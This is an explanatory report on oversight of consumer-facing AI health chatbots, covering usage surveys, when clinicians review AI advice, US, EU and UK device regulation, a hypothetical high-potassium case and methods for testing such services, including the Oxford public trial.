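# Trust and human oversight in consumer-facing AI health services

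## What consumer health AI services do and who stands behind them

A consumer health AI service is an app, chatbot or website in which AI answers members of the public about their own health, with or without a clinician involved. People enter a symptom, laboratory result, discharge letter or list of medicines and get a plain-language explanation, often with a suggested next step. Some services also book appointments or arrange prescription renewals. Current services run on large language models, programs that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next word, then train further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. These models write fluently about almost any medical subject, but this fluency is not evidence that a given sentence is true, and the models can take account only of facts that somebody has supplied.

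Health websites have explained diseases to the public for decades, but individualised medical advice from a machine is newer. Such advice is a diagnosis, or a recommendation on tests, treatment or behaviour, fitted to one person's case. For example, "Your potassium is only slightly high, so you can wait until Monday" is individualised advice, while "Potassium helps the heart to beat regularly" is general information. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes systems that combine what the user types with data from wearable devices and connected medical records to produce a continuing account of that person's health, with possible next steps. The paper notes that a single session can span low-risk and higher-risk functions, so a user who began with sleep tips may end with a recommendation about medication.

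### How many people use them, and why

Press reports put the share of American adults who use AI for health at either 29 or 32 percent. Both figures come from KFF, a US health policy research organisation, but from different survey questions. KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 and found that 32 percent had used AI for physical or mental health information or advice in the past year. In the same poll, 29 percent had used it for physical health and 16 percent for mental health. KFF (2026) then polled 2,480 adults between 7 and 31 May, and 29 percent said they used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17 percent in June 2024.

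The two 29 percent figures are separate findings that happen to agree. TechTarget's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Health to all adult U.S. users* confuses matters by giving the 29 and 17 percent figures without the word "monthly". For the share of adults who used AI for health at all within a year, the right figure is 32 percent, from KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). For regular use and growth over time, it is the May figure of 29 percent. Subtracting one from the other makes no sense. Taken literally, the two polls would mean that nine in ten people who use AI for health do so every month, which seems too many. Use may have grown during the spring, people may answer the two questions by different standards, and each poll has a margin of error of 3 points. Results also depend a good deal on wording. In a Pew Research Center survey that PBS cites, about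 2 in 10 people said they get health information from chatbots at least sometimes.

All of these surveys probably undercount exposure. In KFF's winter poll, 68 percent of adults had looked for health information with a search engine, and many search engines now show AI-generated summaries of their results. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. That is more than the adult population of the United States, so many of them must live in other countries. The figure comes from the company's own data.

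Among people in KFF's winter poll who had used AI for health, the most common major reason was getting quick or immediate information (65 percent). Other major reasons were wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41 percent), feeling more comfortable asking in private (36 percent), receiving test results before they could discuss them with a provider (28 percent), cost (19 percent), and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment (18 percent). Among users under 30, 38 percent gave that last reason, compared with 6 percent of users aged 50 and over. An assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week told PBS that she does not necessarily have the time when a problem feels minor.

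These reasons matter for design because a health chatbot's usual closing advice, "See your doctor", does little for a user who came because she has no doctor. People also ask AI serious health questions. In the winter poll, 19 percent of all adults had used AI to explain a medical test, laboratory result or diagnosis, and 16 percent had used it to help decide whether to seek care. Four in ten users had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes.

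### When a clinician sees the case

The most useful fact for judging a service is whether and when a clinician sees the AI's output. In review before release, a clinician approves, edits or rejects each output before the user or the pharmacy receives it. In review after release, the output takes effect at once and a clinician checks it later. This is called sampled review if the clinician checks only a fraction of cases, such as 10 percent. In live supervision, a clinician watches the conversation as it happens and can stop it.

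Many services have none of these and rely on escalation, passing a user or a case from the AI to a human or to emergency care. Escalation depends on triage, the judgement of how urgently a person needs care and where. Under-triage, or advising less urgent care than the case needs, can harm the patient, while over-triage, or advising more urgent care than it needs, crowds clinics and emergency departments with people who could have stayed at home.

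Athni's *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (2026) compares five services that large technology companies launched between late 2025 and March 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) has later information on ChatGPT Health, and Xie and colleagues describe a Gemini-based health coach from Google's Fitbit.

| Service | When a clinician sees the user's case | Who can use it | Source and date |
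|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (OpenAI) | No clinician step after launch | Signed-in US adults, free and paid accounts | Infobae, November 2026 |
| Claude's health features (Anthropic) | No clinician step | Subscribers to the Pro and Max plans | Athni, April 2026 |
| Fitbit health coach (Google) | No clinician step | Some US Fitbit Premium subscribers, as a preview | Xie and colleagues, for October 2025 |
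| Copilot Health (Microsoft) | Only if the user finds one through its directory | People admitted from a waiting list | Athni, April 2026 |
| One Medical Health AI (Amazon) | On request, or when the AI escalates | One Medical members; others pay per visit | Athni, April 2026 |
| Verily Me (Verily, an Alphabet subsidiary) | A licensed provider reviews the user's records | Free of charge | Athni, April 2026 |

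OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians to write realistic health scenarios and the scoring guides for judging answers. Physicians also tested ChatGPT Health before its launch to US adults in July 2026. This work provides evidence about the product in general, but the launch announcement describes no clinician who reads the answers individual users receive. Among early users, more than 70 percent of health conversations took place outside the dedicated health area. OpenAI now lets people use their connected records in any chat, so a request for a restaurant recommendation can draw on a medical record.

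Claude similarly summarises records, looks for patterns in results and helps users prepare questions for a visit. Deans (2026), in *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*, reports that Syed Mohiuddin, who leads Anthropic's health work, sees AI as ready to help with administrative tasks but thinks that acting for patients needs more complete records and stronger validation. Microsoft also offers answer cards from sources such as Harvard Health, written by experts who have not seen the user's case, and a directory where users can search for clinicians by place, insurance and language.

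Amazon can also arrange care because it owns One Medical, a chain of primary care clinics. Its AI explains results from the user's record, books appointments, coordinates medication renewals and connects users by message to One Medical clinicians for more than 30 common conditions. Verily Me is harder to classify because licensed providers review users' health records and make recommendations, while an AI assistant called Violet answers questions around the clock. Athni fairly calls this a hybrid of AI and clinicians, but a provider who reviews a record has not necessarily read Violet's answers. The start-up Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions in Utah under a state pilot that reduces clinicians' review in stages.

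Amazon and Verily, the companies with clinicians on hand, are also the ones that market their services as compliant with HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. Infobae reports that OpenAI calls its product unsuitable for clinical use and does not offer the contract HIPAA requires when a company handles data for a provider or insurer.

Terms in this market, including those on data use, change within months, and the April entries for Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Verily may already be out of date. In July, OpenAI wrote that it would not train its foundation models on conversations using connected records, whatever training setting the user had chosen. By November, according to Infobae, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" determined whether conversations that mention Health data could be used to improve the models.

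### One blood test, three services

An invented case shows the difference a clinician makes. A 58-year-old woman takes ramipril for high blood pressure. On a Friday evening, her patient portal shows a potassium level of 5.8 millimoles per litre, above the laboratory's upper limit of 5.3. High potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, but the reading may be a false alarm, because blood cells that burst in the sample tube release potassium. Ramipril tends to raise potassium levels. So does the salt substitute she bought last month, which is mostly potassium chloride and is not in her medical record.

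Somebody has to do four jobs. The first is to collect the facts: the result, earlier results, kidney function, medicines, diet and how she feels. The second is to interpret them, which here means judging whether the sample was spoiled or the rise is real, and what could have caused a real rise. The third is to decide whether she repeats the test tonight or next week, and whether she keeps taking the tablet. The fourth is to answer for the decision, which means explaining it afterwards, putting right anything that went wrong and bearing the professional or legal consequences.

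Suppose first that she uses a service with no clinician. The AI reads the result and the ramipril from her record and asks about symptoms. OpenAI warns that connected records may be incomplete or out of date, and her salt substitute comes up only if the AI asks about it or she mentions it. The AI interprets the result and she decides what to do, although the text she reads may sound as if the decision has already been made. No one is clearly accountable for the advice. OpenAI presents its service as a support to medical care, not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and encourages users to discuss medical decisions with their provider. That advice is sound, but she cannot follow it on a Friday night. Xie and colleagues describe a diffusion of accountability when advice produced outside clinical governance causes harm. Her protection is calibrated trust, which means relying on the service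 as much as its accuracy warrants in each case, but she has very little information for judging that accuracy.

When a clinician is available on request, the AI collects and interprets information as before, then offers to connect her with one by message. If she accepts, a clinician reads the exchange, asks what she has been eating, orders a repeat test for the morning and is accountable for that decision as a licensed professional. If the AI treats the result as harmless, or she declines the offer, no clinician learns of the case. The most important decision in such a service is whether to escalate, and the AI and the user make it before a clinician has seen anything. An operator can limit their discretion with a hard stop, which is a fact about the patient, such as a potassium level above a fixed threshold, that must halt the AI's decision and send the case to a clinician.

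In the last version, which is hypothetical and matches none of the six products in the table, a clinician approves each answer. The AI drafts a reply saying that the potassium is slightly raised, probably because of the ramipril, and that she should repeat the test within a few days and keep taking her tablets. The clinician sees the draft with the facts beneath it and approves, edits or rejects it. A named person now makes the decision and is accountable for it. But the clinician is checking an interpretation instead of forming one, and is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The AI also still collects the facts, so if it never asked about salt, the draft looks sound and the clinician approves it.

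When a reviewing clinician signs off on an AI error, concordance rises and the catch rate falls. Concordance is the share of cases in which the clinician agrees with the AI's decision. The catch rate is the share of AI errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer notices and corrects.

### The limit on clinicians' time

Having clinicians approve every answer is hard to do at scale, because the AI can answer thousands of people in the same minute while a clinician reads one case at a time. For illustration, if a service gives 10,000 answers a day and a clinician needs three minutes for each, reading them all takes 500 hours a day, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing a 10 percent sample would take 50 hours, or six to seven shifts, but 9,000 answers a day would then reach users without any clinician having read them. At three minutes per answer, reviewing one answer a week for each of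 the 300 million people in OpenAI's count would take 375,000 clinicians working 40 hours a week.

An operator can also cut the review time to 90 seconds a case. Clinicians can then review the 10,000 answers in only about 31 shifts, but they have half as long on each case to notice that nobody asked about salt.

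## Deciding what the AI may say and do without a clinician

Clinicians cannot read every answer, so an operator has to decide which answers can be given without a clinician's review. It makes sense to decide this separately for each function, meaning each thing the service does for a user, such as showing a result or suggesting a date for a repeat test. A single decision for the whole service would be too broad, because one chat can mix low-risk and high-risk functions.

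### Three questions for every function

The operator starts by listing everything the AI will do when users ask, including things the company never advertised. If testers ask a chatbot fifty times whether to stop a drug and it advises them ten times, the list has to include advice on stopping drugs. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, argue for setting oversight by what a system enables people to do. Otherwise a developer can avoid scrutiny by marketing a product as non-clinical when it triages symptoms or advises on medicines.

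For each function, the operator then asks whether the output is tailored to one person, how harmful a wrong answer would be, and whether the user could notice the error and undo it.

A simple test for fit is to swap in another user's facts and see whether the output changes. The answer puts the function on one of four levels:

- General information is the same for everybody: "Doctors often repeat a high potassium test, because damaged blood cells can raise the reading."
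- An explanation of a result restates one person's data in plain words, without naming a cause or recommending anything: "Your potassium was 5.8, and this laboratory's upper limit is 5.3."
- Individualised medical advice gives a diagnosis or a recommendation: "Your ramipril has probably raised your potassium, so repeat the test on Monday."
- An action changes something outside the conversation, for example by sending a prescription to a pharmacy.

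A single sentence can both explain a test result and give advice. Calling a result "slightly high" describes it, but also implies that the reader need not hurry. Operators would do well to treat any word about degree or urgency as advice unless it comes from the laboratory's own report.

When judging how bad a wrong answer would be, the operator should consider false reassurance as well as false alarm, and the worst plausible outcome among the people who will use the service. Many potassium readings of 5.8 are harmless, but some belong to people with failing kidneys. Liu and Liu would also increase oversight when the problem is more urgent, the harm is more permanent, the output is easier to act on, or the service reaches more people. The effect of reach is easy to underestimate. Suppose one answer in 5,000 harms somebody. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and errs at that rate harms one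 patient in 250 working days, or about one a year. A service that gives 10,000 answers a day harms two people every day.

A user needs to be able to both notice an error and undo it. If an app books the wrong clinic, she can see the address and change the booking, but if it wrongly tells her that a result is harmless, nothing on the screen reveals the mistake. Liu and Liu call this a verification gap and consider it especially dangerous for the roughly 80 million Americans with limited health literacy. Omissions, such as the unasked question about salt, are the hardest errors to notice.

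A workable rule is that the AI may perform a function alone if the worst plausible error is minor, or if it is moderate and the user can notice and undo it in time. Any other function needs a clinician, a narrower design or removal from the service. General information and explanations will usually pass, while advice and actions will usually fail. However, booking an appointment passes even though it is an action. An article on paracetamol doses for children is general information, but it fails unless a clinician has checked the text beforehand, because it could give the wrong dose.

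The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar scheme. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI plots a function's activity against the consequences of relying on a wrong output. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the activity axis has four positions: information that directs nothing, information that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, likens the scheme to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity.

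FDA's chart has no axis for the user's ability to notice an error. In its paper, FDA does ask whether outputs aimed at patients are inherently riskier than those aimed at professionals, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They usually are, since a nurse may recognise a wrong dose that a patient would take. The chart also rates a score for future heart disease as less risky than a strongly worded recommendation to go to an emergency department. In a consumer service, the score can be the riskier of the two, because a falsely low one may keep someone at home.

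### What US device law adds

The three questions do not determine whether a function is lawful or needs authorisation. Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, unless an exclusion applies. FDA can require evidence before a device goes on sale. Congress wrote two relevant exclusions in 2016, one for wellness software and one for software that supports health professionals' decisions. FDA explained how it interprets them in two guidances on 6 January 2026, and reissued the second with a minor correction on 29 January. Guidances bind neither FDA nor companies, but they show where FDA intends to enforce the law.

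FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that software must meet, without exception, to qualify for the decision-support exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as continuous glucose monitor readings. It must work from medical information, which can include a single laboratory result in a patient's record. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

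A chatbot that reads one potassium result and tells the patient what to do may well meet the criteria about data. It is still a device, because FDA states that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers meet that definition.

The exclusion makes sense only if a trained person checks the software's recommendations before they are used in a patient's care. FDA recommends that makers give this person a plain-language account of the inputs, the method and the clinical validation, and identify any missing patient data. The professional can then compare the recommendation with their own knowledge and reject it. The same material would not give a patient the training to judge it. FDA does not extend the exclusion to urgent decisions, even for professionals, because they are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It also notes that time pressure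 increases automation bias, which leads people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. A patient without clinical training is a much weaker check than a hurried doctor.

FDA relaxed one point in January. Software that gives a professional a single recommendation, when only one is clinically appropriate, still fails the criteria, but FDA does not intend to enforce the law against it. The product must meet all the other conditions, so the change does not help a service that advises patients directly. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA can withdraw this kind of leniency whenever it chooses.

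Software that counts as a medical device can still be offered to patients. Under older policies, FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient software, and it says it supports wider patient access to safe and effective tools. FDA has a separate policy for assessing the device functions of products that also have other functions, which is another reason to keep the list of functions accurate. Putting a clinician between the AI and the patient can also change the legal analysis, so some developers build software that withholds advice until a doctor approves it.

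The wellness exclusion covers little of what a health chatbot does, although it looks more promising for a consumer product. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that serve only general wellness, such as sleep, fitness, stress or weight management. Such a product may mention a chronic disease only to say that healthy habits may help reduce its risk or help people live well with it. A product falls outside the policy if its labelling, advertising, interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, prompts specific clinical action, or gives treatment guidance.

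A wellness product may tell a user that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but the notice must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, include a clinical threshold or recommend treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, since the product can advise a visit but cannot explain why. They also find the guidance inconsistent, because it permits validated clinical values in one place and bars clinical thresholds in another.

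Lawyers disagree about how much the January guidances changed. Gonzalez and Newberger write that FDA greatly expanded the range of products that can count as wellness products and in effect reversed its warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of wearables that estimate blood pressure. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes useful clarifications but no major change. Gonzalez and Newberger have the stronger argument for wrist sensors. Little has changed for a chatbot that interprets blood tests, because it was outside both exclusions before and still is.

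### What remains uncertain for chatbots

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended use, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single use. OpenAI's chatbot can discuss a particular user's potassium level despite the company's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment. Neither January guidance settles how to weigh such a disclaimer against what the product actually does. According to Mondaq, FDA's August paper lists uncertainty about the true bounds of a device's intended use among the particular risks of generative AI.

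FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not resolve the matter either. FDA presents the paper as material for discussion, with no change of policy, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the paper's risk chart does not establish whether a function is a device or what evidence its maker must supply. Comments closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of them. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, since the states license doctors and FDA regulates devices.

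The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so FDA has no approved product to use as a precedent. Consumer health chatbots are already in daily use, and their operators are working under rules that nobody has yet applied to a product like theirs. A cautious operator can assume that functions giving individualised advice are device functions and get legal advice on each one before launch.

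### Mental health and the states

US authorities have discussed and restricted AI more in mental health than in any other area. The Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises FDA but does not make rules, devoted its November 2025 meeting to digital mental health devices that use generative AI. FDA asked the members to consider a hypothetical chatbot that treats adults with depression, first by prescription and then without one.

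Illinois was one of two states that had already acted. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent in some cases, for supplementary support. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic communication with clients, or produce treatment plans without their review and approval. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy.

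Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, bars companies from offering an AI system specifically programmed to do work that would count as professional mental or behavioural health care if a person did it. Penalties reach $15,000. The words "specifically programmed" matter because they describe a therapy app much better than a general chatbot in which a user starts to talk about despair. An operator whose service was built for blood tests will still encounter such conversations and should classify them as a separate function, because the consequences of an error are severe and the user may be in no state to notice it.

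Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes five lawsuits, settled in January 2026, in which families alleged that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and severe mental health crises. Their complaints included missing escalation protocols and age checks. The settlements do not establish that the allegations were true. Holland & Knight also find that some states restrict chatbots, while others, such as Utah, waive parts of their prescribing law for supervised trials. In both kinds of state, lawmakers expect licensed humans to remain accountable.

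### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no counterpart to the American exclusion for software that professionals can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease in individual people, but software for lifestyle and well-being is not. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally belongs in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. An independent certification organisation called a notified body must assess products in class IIa or above before they are sold. A chatbot that interprets a user's potassium level and recommends a next step would probably need this assessment today.

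The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of duties. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require a clinician to approve each answer, so sampled review by trained staff who can halt the service might satisfy it if the risk is low enough.

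It is less clear who would oversee a consumer service. The Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent people, but someone who uses an app privately is not a deployer under the Act. An operator that leaves oversight to its users therefore takes a legal risk as well as a clinical one, and would be safer employing the overseers itself.

The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and the later one applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would apply to them only through device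 law. Operators should check the outcome of that proposal before they design for August 2028. The postponement does not affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Whether these cover a product also depends on its intended purpose. The MHRA said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, while a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is one. In Great Britain, much health software is still in the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers declare their own compliance, and the MHRA plans to move more of it into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The UK has no general AI statute with an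 equivalent of Article 14, so an operator's oversight duties there come from device law and professional standards.

### Sorting a blood-test app

The hypothetical woman from the previous section, who takes ramipril and has a potassium level of 5.8, now has an app with six functions. The table sorts these functions using the three questions, before any legal check.

| Function | Level | Worst plausible error | Can she notice and undo it? | Decision |
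|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article on potassium in food | General information | It omits salt substitutes | Partly, from other sources | AI alone, using text a clinician has checked |
| Her result beside the laboratory's range | Explanation of a result | Wrong unit or wrong range | Yes, if the original report is on the same screen | AI alone, with a hard stop for dangerous values |
| When to repeat the test | Individualised medical advice | She waits with a dangerous level | No | Clinician decides |
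| "Metabolic wellness" score | Presented as an explanation, works as a diagnosis | A high score hides diabetes | No | Remove the score, or have a clinician interpret it |
| Reminder that suggests skipping a dose | Individualised medical advice | She misses a vital medicine | Rarely in time | Clinician decides on any change |
| Ramipril renewal sent to the pharmacy | Action | She continues a drug that is harming her | Rarely | Licensed prescriber decides |

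The wellness score is a hard case because the app never mentions a disease. The score combines triglycerides, a type of blood fat, with HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, and the app shows a user 41 out of 100 in red. If the score turns red at an HbA1c of 6.5 percent, the level at which doctors diagnose diabetes, a red score then means that she has reached a diagnostic threshold, but the app doesn't identify it. A green score may be worse. HbA1c can read falsely low after heavy blood loss, so the score could wrongly reassure a user who has no way of knowing that this applies to her.

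Hiding the threshold from users is a weak basis for claiming that the score counts as wellness in the US, since FDA looks at functionality as well as wording. The blood sample is also a problem. FDA gives the example of a product that draws athletes' blood from a vein, tests it for lactic acid and advises them on the results, and says that the product is not low-risk because it pierces the skin. An app whose operator arranges the blood draw closely resembles that product. The comparison is less certain if the user uploads a result from her doctor's laboratory, but the problem with the threshold remains.

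The operator could soften the score enough to comply, but the app would then advise the user to see a professional and not be allowed to tell her that her blood sugar is high. She would be better off with the plain number, the laboratory's range and a clinician who can explain them.

An AI can send the reminder "Take your ramipril at 8 pm" without a clinician because it only repeats a doctor's prescription. The reminder becomes treatment advice when the app reads a patient's new potassium result and adds, "You may want to skip tonight's tablet." Missing one dose of ramipril rarely does harm. But the same feature also covers epilepsy medicine, where a missed dose can bring on a seizure, so the operator has to classify the feature by the most dangerous drug on its list. Liu and Liu cite case reports of AI outputs that encouraged users to taper psychiatric medicines abruptly.

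FDA's closest example to an AI suggesting that a patient skip a dose is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal. FDA treats that software as a medical device because its user is not a health professional and the decision is urgent. The suggestion to skip a dose is also addressed to the patient, who has to act on it the same evening.

Deleting the suggestion does not fully solve the problem. If the app has the potassium result and still sends its usual 8 pm reminder, she will reasonably conclude that the tablet is safe. The better design is a hard stop, where the app responds to a potassium level above the set threshold by suspending the automatic reminder and passing the case to a clinician or pharmacist, who tells her what to do about that evening's dose. The threshold and the staff have to be in place before the feature goes live, because suspending the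 reminder without follow-up amounts to advising her to skip the dose.

### The argument from access

Limits of this kind can keep useful advice from people who have few alternatives. KFF found that some people turn to AI because they have no regular provider or cannot get an appointment. Without it, they may have only a search engine, a relative or nothing at all. An AI answer that is right most of the time could be better than any of these, and judging the AI against an attentive doctor means judging it against care these users do not have. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device makers and AI developers, makes a related argument. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools, though it also says that rules can be miscalibrated in either direction.

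The fact that some people have no doctor is a strong argument against a blanket ban on health chatbots, but a weaker one against limits on particular functions. An undetected error is most dangerous for these people because no one will see them next month and correct it, and false reassurance can delay their care further. Under such limits, they would still get general information and explanations, which answer many of the questions people bring to these services. Clinicians could then spend their time on the cases that need them. If 5 percent of the 10,000 daily answers in the earlier illustration require a clinician, at three minutes each, reviewing them takes 25 hours, or about three shifts instead of the 63 needed to review every answer.

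An operator that blocks the AI's advice needs to offer a substitute the user can reach at that hour, such as a nurse on call, a pharmacist or an open urgent care clinic. Otherwise, a user who reads "I can't advise on that, please see your doctor" at ten at night may paste the same question into a chatbot with fewer limits. The operator can also let the AI recommend more urgent care on its own but require a clinician to make any recommendation to wait. This will send some people to emergency departments unnecessarily, which costs money and adds to crowding. But when a user has a potassium of 5.8 and nobody has checked her kidney function, a possibly unnecessary visit is easier to justify than the risk of telling her to wait.

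## Testing the service with the people who will use it

When an operator sorts a service's functions on paper, it relies on guesses about users, for example that they will notice a wrong unit if the original report is on the same screen. The operator has to test these guesses before launch. The cheapest tests use exam questions and measure a model's knowledge. Graded sample conversations show how well it replies to a realistic message, and simulated patients show how it handles a whole exchange. Only tests with the public show what people decide after using the service.

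### Exam questions

Questions from medical licensing exams give the model a complete written case and a choice of answers. A low score is a good reason to reject a model, but a high score is much weaker evidence in its favor, because the examiner has already collected the facts and put them in medical language. In the potassium example, an exam question would mention the salt substitute.

The format of a question also changes the score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models on matching triage questions, and they scored 63.6 percent in a constrained format and 70.1 percent in natural wording. One of the paper's structured prompts tells the model to choose a letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question first. A test like that penalises a service for asking a question before it answers, which its operator should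 want it to do.

### Graded sample conversations

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations that OpenAI wrote with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model writes the next reply. According to TechRound, doctors wrote a checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria across all the checklists. Each criterion can add as many as 10 points or subtract points for a harmful answer. For the woman with high potassium, a model might gain points for asking about kidney function and lose them for telling her to stop ramipril.

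Another model, GPT-4.1, does the grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's judgements matched doctors' about as often as doctors' judgements matched each other.

The most recent scores come from a related test, HealthBench Professional. Vellum, an AI software vendor, reports OpenAI's figures of 63.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. These figures are provisional, since OpenAI corrected some of Astra's HealthBench values on 22 September 2026. The test's name suggests that it covers professional use, so the scores may be a poor guide to how well the models would serve a worried patient. Each score is a share of the available points, so 63.4 percent does not mean that 63.4 percent of the answers were safe.

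An average score can also hide poor answers in the cases that matter most. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average, and that models were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. Newer models may have improved on this. But HealthBench stops after one reply, so it cannot show whether the user would have answered the model's questions or followed its advice.

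### Simulated patients

In this kind of test, a second language model plays the patient. An operator can run thousands of conversations overnight, include emergencies that are too rare to wait for in real use, and repeat the whole set after every update.

Simulated patients are good at keeping to their script. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) used them to test a decision aid for antidepressants, and an AI judge rated 96.6 percent of the 8,210 medical details they gave as accurate. Real patients forget things, play them down and answer a different question from the one asked. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared simulated and human patients with depression and found that they behave differently in several ways.

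Tests can also miss errors when one model fills several roles. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 powered one of the triage tools, played its patients and judged the results. A model that doesn't ask about salt substitutes as the triage tool may also fail to notice the omission as the judge. Operators should use a different model for each role and have clinicians read a sample of the conversations.

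Scripted and simulated patients are still useful for finding a known fault. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha et al., 2026) presents four cases that open with a vague message and become alarming later. One patient first mentions vomiting and "maybe food poisoning", then turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. The researchers ran the cases in July 2026 on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

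The researchers then added a short instruction to ask first and advise afterwards, and the number fell from 9 to 0. However, the instruction did not ensure that the models asked the decisive question. Only one of the three asked about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply to the vomiting patient, compared with none before. OpenAI had claimed in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at asking for relevant context. When Hua and colleagues typed the vomiting message into that model in July, it asked about medical conditions at the bottom of a long reply that began with fluids, toast and rice, and a sick person might not read that far.

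### The Oxford trial

The most thorough test with the public so far is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024, with quotas to match the national population.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the right choice of care from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, as real cases do.

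The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. They said which service they needed and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later replaced the participants with simulated ones.

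| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Participants using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Participants using their usual sources | 47% | About 43% |

The 47 percent given here for control group participants who named a relevant condition comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, because the paper's text does not state that percentage. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used a model, a statistically clear difference.

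The trial found no significant difference between the groups in the care people chose. It had 600 responses per group, so by a rough calculation it could have missed a true difference of about 5 percentage points in either direction. People in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the scenario required.

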